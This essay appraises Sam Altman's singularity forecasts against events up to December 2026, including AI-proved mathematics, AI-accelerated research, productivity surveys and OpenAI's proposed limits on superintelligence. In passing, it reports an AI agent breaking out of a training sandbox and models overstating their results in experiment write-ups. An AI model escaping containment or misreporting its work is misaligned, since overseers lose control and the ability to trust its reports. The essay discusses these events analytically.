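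Sceptics seldom offer a measurable test, but Tom's Hardware proposed one that doesn't depend on the nature of intelligence. In an intelligence explosion, the capability obtained from each unit of computing power should climb steeply, whereas according to OpenAI's own figures, the cost of a unit of capability was rising. The test needs care because the best model can become more expensive to run while the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls. Mowshowitz, for instance, noted in June 2025 that the price of OpenAI's o3 had dropped by 80%.

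Part of the disagreement is only about what "singularity" means. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which requires much less than Vinge's loss of prediction and control. By that definition, AI that speeds up AI research may be enough. Marcus had complained about the shifting terms in May 2026, before the podcast, when he shared a post accusing Altman of having promoted the singularity for years and then pivoted when it became inconvenient. Marcus called this a "bait-and-switch" (Marcus, 2026). If Altman had dropped the idea, he returned to it within three months.

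### A sceptic who changed his mind

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was a sceptic for many years. In an old blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, he allowed that superintelligent AI might exist within a century but thought it less likely than enthusiasts supposed. Huxiu's *奇迹与恐惧的年代* (2026) recounts that in 2009 he said it might take thousands of years for all he knew. By 2023 he had publicly admitted his mistake, which was to demand evidence from people who predicted upheaval but not from people who assumed the world would stay as it was.

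That admission is also relevant to Altman's claim that people will still swim in lakes, which is a forecast about a decade of superintelligence and needs reasons like any other. Asked for his own probability that AI would destroy humanity, Aaronson said 2%. He had taken the geometric mean of the roughly 50% that his rationalist friends found reasonable and the 0.1% that his other friends did (√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022), and joked that both camps could now despise him equally. Even a 2% chance of that outcome makes the "will" in Altman's claim too strong.

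Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, concluded in September that the singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed". He recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptics like him named warning signs that would change their minds, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving the most famous open problems in mathematics, and he wrote that both had now happened. He said that in 2006 he would "absolutely" have agreed that the news of recent weeks looked like the beginning of a singularity.

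Aaronson's test shows that AI has passed the sceptics' old milestones, but not that those milestones were well chosen. People once wrongly expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. AI might likewise solve great mathematical problems without setting off a runaway process. But Aaronson is right to complain about what he calls a "shell game", in which sceptics dismiss each achievement once it arrives and ask to be woken for the next one.

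The results of 2026 count most against claims about what AI could not do soon. Marcus's charge that Altman was overstating what AI would soon do looks much weaker, since Altman had predicted that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and in mathematics they did. *Humanity in the Age of AI* is also harder to defend as a description of the present, although people can still argue over whether the July incident counts as strategic misalignment. The results don't affect Riemer and Peter's objection to the word "singularity", because no theorem can settle whether Vinge's definition or Altman's is right.

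The economist John Quiggin raises a different doubt, about the economy. In October 2026, a month after Aaronson's post, he republished his 2005 review of Ray Kurzweil's book on the singularity. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, jokes that superhuman AI is twenty years away, "like fusion power". That forecast is hard to defend for mathematics, but he directs readers to the review's discussion of demand elasticity, which measures how much more of something people buy as it gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls tenfold and people buy ten times as much, they spend the same amount on it. A technology can therefore improve enormously while its share of the economy stays small, and mathematical breakthroughs are weak evidence about whether AI will escape that pattern.

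Measured by Altman's list, Aaronson's life in 2026 had changed very little. He says he still unloads the dishwasher and clips his toenails. But he also says he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, and he no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

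## What the record to December 2026 shows on the disputed points

Altman dated only a few of the forecasts in "The Gentle Singularity". He thought that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. His company, OpenAI, was more cautious five months later, in November 2025. It expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It allowed that it could be wrong, and the discoveries of 2026 turned out to be very large.

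### A burst of mathematics

On 6 October 2026, eleven months after that forecast, OpenAI published 372 results on open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls it perhaps the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made headway on roughly one in eleven. It completely solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The solutions included 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000.

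Six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, rather than as a conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

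djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months. The answer was 32, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The best earlier year had brought four. Since the 34 years before 2026 averaged fewer than one a year, the pace had risen more than sixtyfold.

These numbers are compatible with Altman's smooth curve, even though they look like a sharp break. Suppose a system solves an open problem as soon as its ability exceeds the problem's difficulty. Mathematicians have already solved most of the problems within their own reach, so the unsolved ones are concentrated just beyond it. A system that improves steadily would therefore solve almost nothing new until it reached that level, and then a great many problems within a few months.

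*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how this looked from inside the field. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to the power ω, and computer scientists had been trying to find ω since the late 1960s. OpenAI's October release showed that ω is at most 9/4, and on 24 November the company released a proof that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson wrote that such questions were now getting answered without the usual slow accumulation of clues.

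A smooth trend did not make the results foreseeable either. In November 2025, OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI had been falling about 40-fold a year, or halving roughly every ten weeks, yet it still expected only very small discoveries in 2026. OpenAI could not predict from the trend in cost which problems AI would solve.

Some people loosely anticipated the Riemann proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner the night before he heard the news, at which someone asked whether AI still needed several more years to prove it. He told them not to be sure of such things any more. The hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie exactly on a particular line. Mathematicians had long known that the zeros lie less than 1/2 away from it, and AI had recently lowered that bound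 to 3/8. Anyone following the subject could therefore see that the bound was shrinking, but could hardly have predicted that it would drop to zero overnight.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman, in an interview on the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's podcast released on 6 December 2026, said the order of coming discoveries would probably be "very unpredictable" but the trend seemed certain. According to Sanders, he also said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. These remarks bring him closer to Vinge, who described the singularity as the point at which people's models of the future stop working. They also fit poorly with the unqualified "will" in his sentence about the 2030s, although human habits may well be easier to predict than inventions.

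### AI research and robots

The speed of any takeoff depends more on how much AI accelerates AI research than on theorems. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If the part Claude led had taken no time and the rest had gone on as before, the research would have run 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

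METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, estimated a larger effect in a report that Anthropic commissioned. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The two estimates can both be right, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. But Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors, so outsiders can do little to check the figure.

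In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave two models a harder task. They had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and they could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

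So AI was doing a large and fast-growing share of the work in 2026, while people still supplied at least some of the important ideas. Altman's 2025 phrase, "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", remains a fair description, though the process has advanced since then. A doubled pace of research is well short of the decade of research in a year that he raised as a possibility. AI's results in mathematics may also overstate what it can do in AI research, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method requires expensive experiments.

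The robot forecast runs to the end of 2027, and Altman said only that robots "may" arrive by then. He did not define what would count as success. Machines have welded cars and vacuumed floors for years, so he presumably meant robots that can do many different jobs in places not designed for them. His loop of robots building robots requires far more, since it starts with a million humanoids. The breakthroughs of 2026 are weak evidence about robots because they almost entirely involved work with symbols rather than physical objects.

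### Getting used to it

Altman's claim that wonders become routine has held up surprisingly well among the people with most reason to be astonished. In November 2026 the computer scientist Yupan Liu posted a proof that, in a certain kind of quantum protocol, two messages are as powerful as three or more. Aaronson wrote that as recently as 2025 it would have been one of the year's top results in complexity theory. Yet days after it appeared, he had to remind himself "it had even happened", and Liu's use of AI caused no surprise. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then five days old, already felt to him like old news.

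But Aaronson was far from calm. In the same post he wrote that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity. Altman argued that advances come to seem routine because people's expectations catch up, but Aaronson's had not. He had forgotten Liu's theorem because larger ones kept following it, which is closer to being overwhelmed than to adapting.

djbinder reports that most mathematicians were shocked and disoriented, and compares them with professional Go players after the program AlphaGo beat the best of them. The players could carry on, because Go is a contest between people. Mathematics is cumulative, and once someone or something has proved a theorem, nobody needs to prove it again. This is a difficulty for Altman's list, in which playing games and expressing creativity stand side by side. A game survives the arrival of a stronger player, but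 a mathematician's creativity is partly a matter of getting there first.

Most people noticed little of this, since mathematicians are a tiny group. Three days after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results, though he expected some of the ideas to prove useful eventually. Related consequences came about eight weeks after the release, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Sanders reports that US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat to the public. Daily life went on, but that now depended partly on the two companies telling the government before anyone else found the same weaknesses.

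The public does not seem comfortable with the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The poll measured opinions about AI, not how hard people find their own lives, and someone can think AI is moving too fast while managing perfectly well. Still, what people say they feel is relevant evidence, because Altman forecast that living through the change would *feel* manageable.

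### Two or three times as productive

Robin Hanson had looked to wages to test Altman's claim that scientists were already two or three times more productive with AI. *AI in Science*, published in September 2026 by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, offers a more direct check. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week.

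Take a 40-hour week and assume that the scientists now produce in 33 hours what used to take them 40. Their output per hour has then risen by a factor of

40 / (40 − 7) ≈ 1.2.

They would have to save 20 hours a week to be twice as productive on this measure, and nearly 27 to be three times as productive. The gain is even smaller if they work longer weeks, at about 1.16 times for a 50-hour week.

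Hours saved can understate the benefit if AI lets scientists do work they would not have attempted otherwise. Some individuals may well have tripled their output, and Altman claimed only that scientists said so, without saying how many. But his figure was far too high as a description of scientists in general, even though the survey came fifteen months after the essay, when the models were much better, and nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day.

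The survey also suggests why the gain was modest. About 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. AI had made ideas easier to produce without making experiments equally easy, and Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. This makes a slow transition more likely, which some people hope for, but it makes it less likely that faster science will soon make everyone richer, as Altman promises.

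His forecast about employment is harder to test, because he gave no date for "whole classes of jobs going away". A low unemployment rate in 2026 would not refute it, and a high one could have other causes. A professor whose main skill has lost its value also still counts as employed, so headline figures can miss this kind of loss.

Altman has also made the promised wealth harder to measure. In the December interview he called AI "massively deflationary" and said that GDP might go down while the quality of life went up a lot, according to Sanders. This is possible in principle, because GDP adds up what people pay for things, and they would pay less for those that became nearly free. But the essay relies on growing wealth to pay for new policies. Governments tax money incomes and spending, so if a society became richer only through falling prices, those policies might be no easier to fund.

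### The call for limits

Altman ended his 2025 essay with the wish "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." By the autumn of 2026 he was taking steps to bring this about. In September he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards on the most advanced AI, and on 30 November he and Greg Brockman published "People must remain in control of the future".

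In that statement, OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also asks for limits on how much smarter than people AI can get. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the statement's two principles. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman and Brockman add that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

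The largest change from 2025 concerns alignment. In the essay, Altman proposed solving alignment first and then spreading superintelligence as widely as possible. In the new statement, he and Brockman warn that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). They thereby concede much of the argument for gradual disempowerment, although their concern is that people won't understand the AI, while Kulveit and colleagues worried mainly about competition.

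The Riemann proof illustrates the worry on a small scale. People know the proof is correct because Lean has checked it, but Aaronson thinks they may take years to understand the year's solutions. This does little harm with a theorem, but nothing like Lean exists to check a superintelligence's plan to reorganise an economy, so people who did not understand the plan could only trust it or refuse it.

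Altman has also changed his mind about when to act. In 2025 he trusted society to make mistakes, learn and adapt quickly. He now wants proof of safety before each step, which makes sense if some mistakes leave no chance to learn from them. In the December interview he said his confidence in starting full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". Sanders reports that he thought limits on its speed and extent were more important than a rule giving everyone access to new models before developers use them for automated research. He now ranks wide access, the second half of his 2025 plan, below control.

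Altman came to this position gradually. In November 2025, OpenAI had already asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached self-improving systems. It also wrote that typical regulation probably could not do much if superintelligence spread at a speed humanity had never seen. Altman still holds much of the view he set out in "The Gentle Singularity". He wants to build superintelligence and leave it to society to decide how far it should go. He doesn't think the limit has to last forever, because he expects people to "get smarter". He does not explain how they would do so fast enough to keep up with machines that have just surpassed the world's mathematicians.

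OpenAI has named no limit, which is the obvious weakness. Constantin points out that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

OpenAI does at least propose a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next a probability *p*₁, then *p*₂ for the one after, and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

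exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/10 scores 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The 2025 essay did not specify what quantity the smooth curve described, and this score provides one. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

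Perplexity is an incomplete basis for limits. It ranks models against each other, but the limits are supposed to hold relative to people, and a person's skill at guessing the next word is a poor guide to whether they can supervise a machine. Pachocki describes other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training on prediction. A company could therefore comply with a perplexity limit and still make its system much more capable by harnessing that intelligence better.

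Downes's verdict is nevertheless a little harsh. Whether people can still monitor a model is a real criterion, even without a number. By its own account, which Constantin reports, OpenAI has already stopped once, halting training and tests of its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a training sandbox. The company says the halt came "at a real competitive cost", and it argues for shared rules because a company that pauses alone falls behind those that don't.

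It remains unclear who would make the rules binding. Sanders reports Altman as saying that governments would need to impose the limit on how intelligent AI may become, while Stanciuc, writing about the same interview, reports that he asked AI companies to agree on limits among themselves. Companies could agree sooner than governments could act, but any company could leave the agreement if a rival took the lead.
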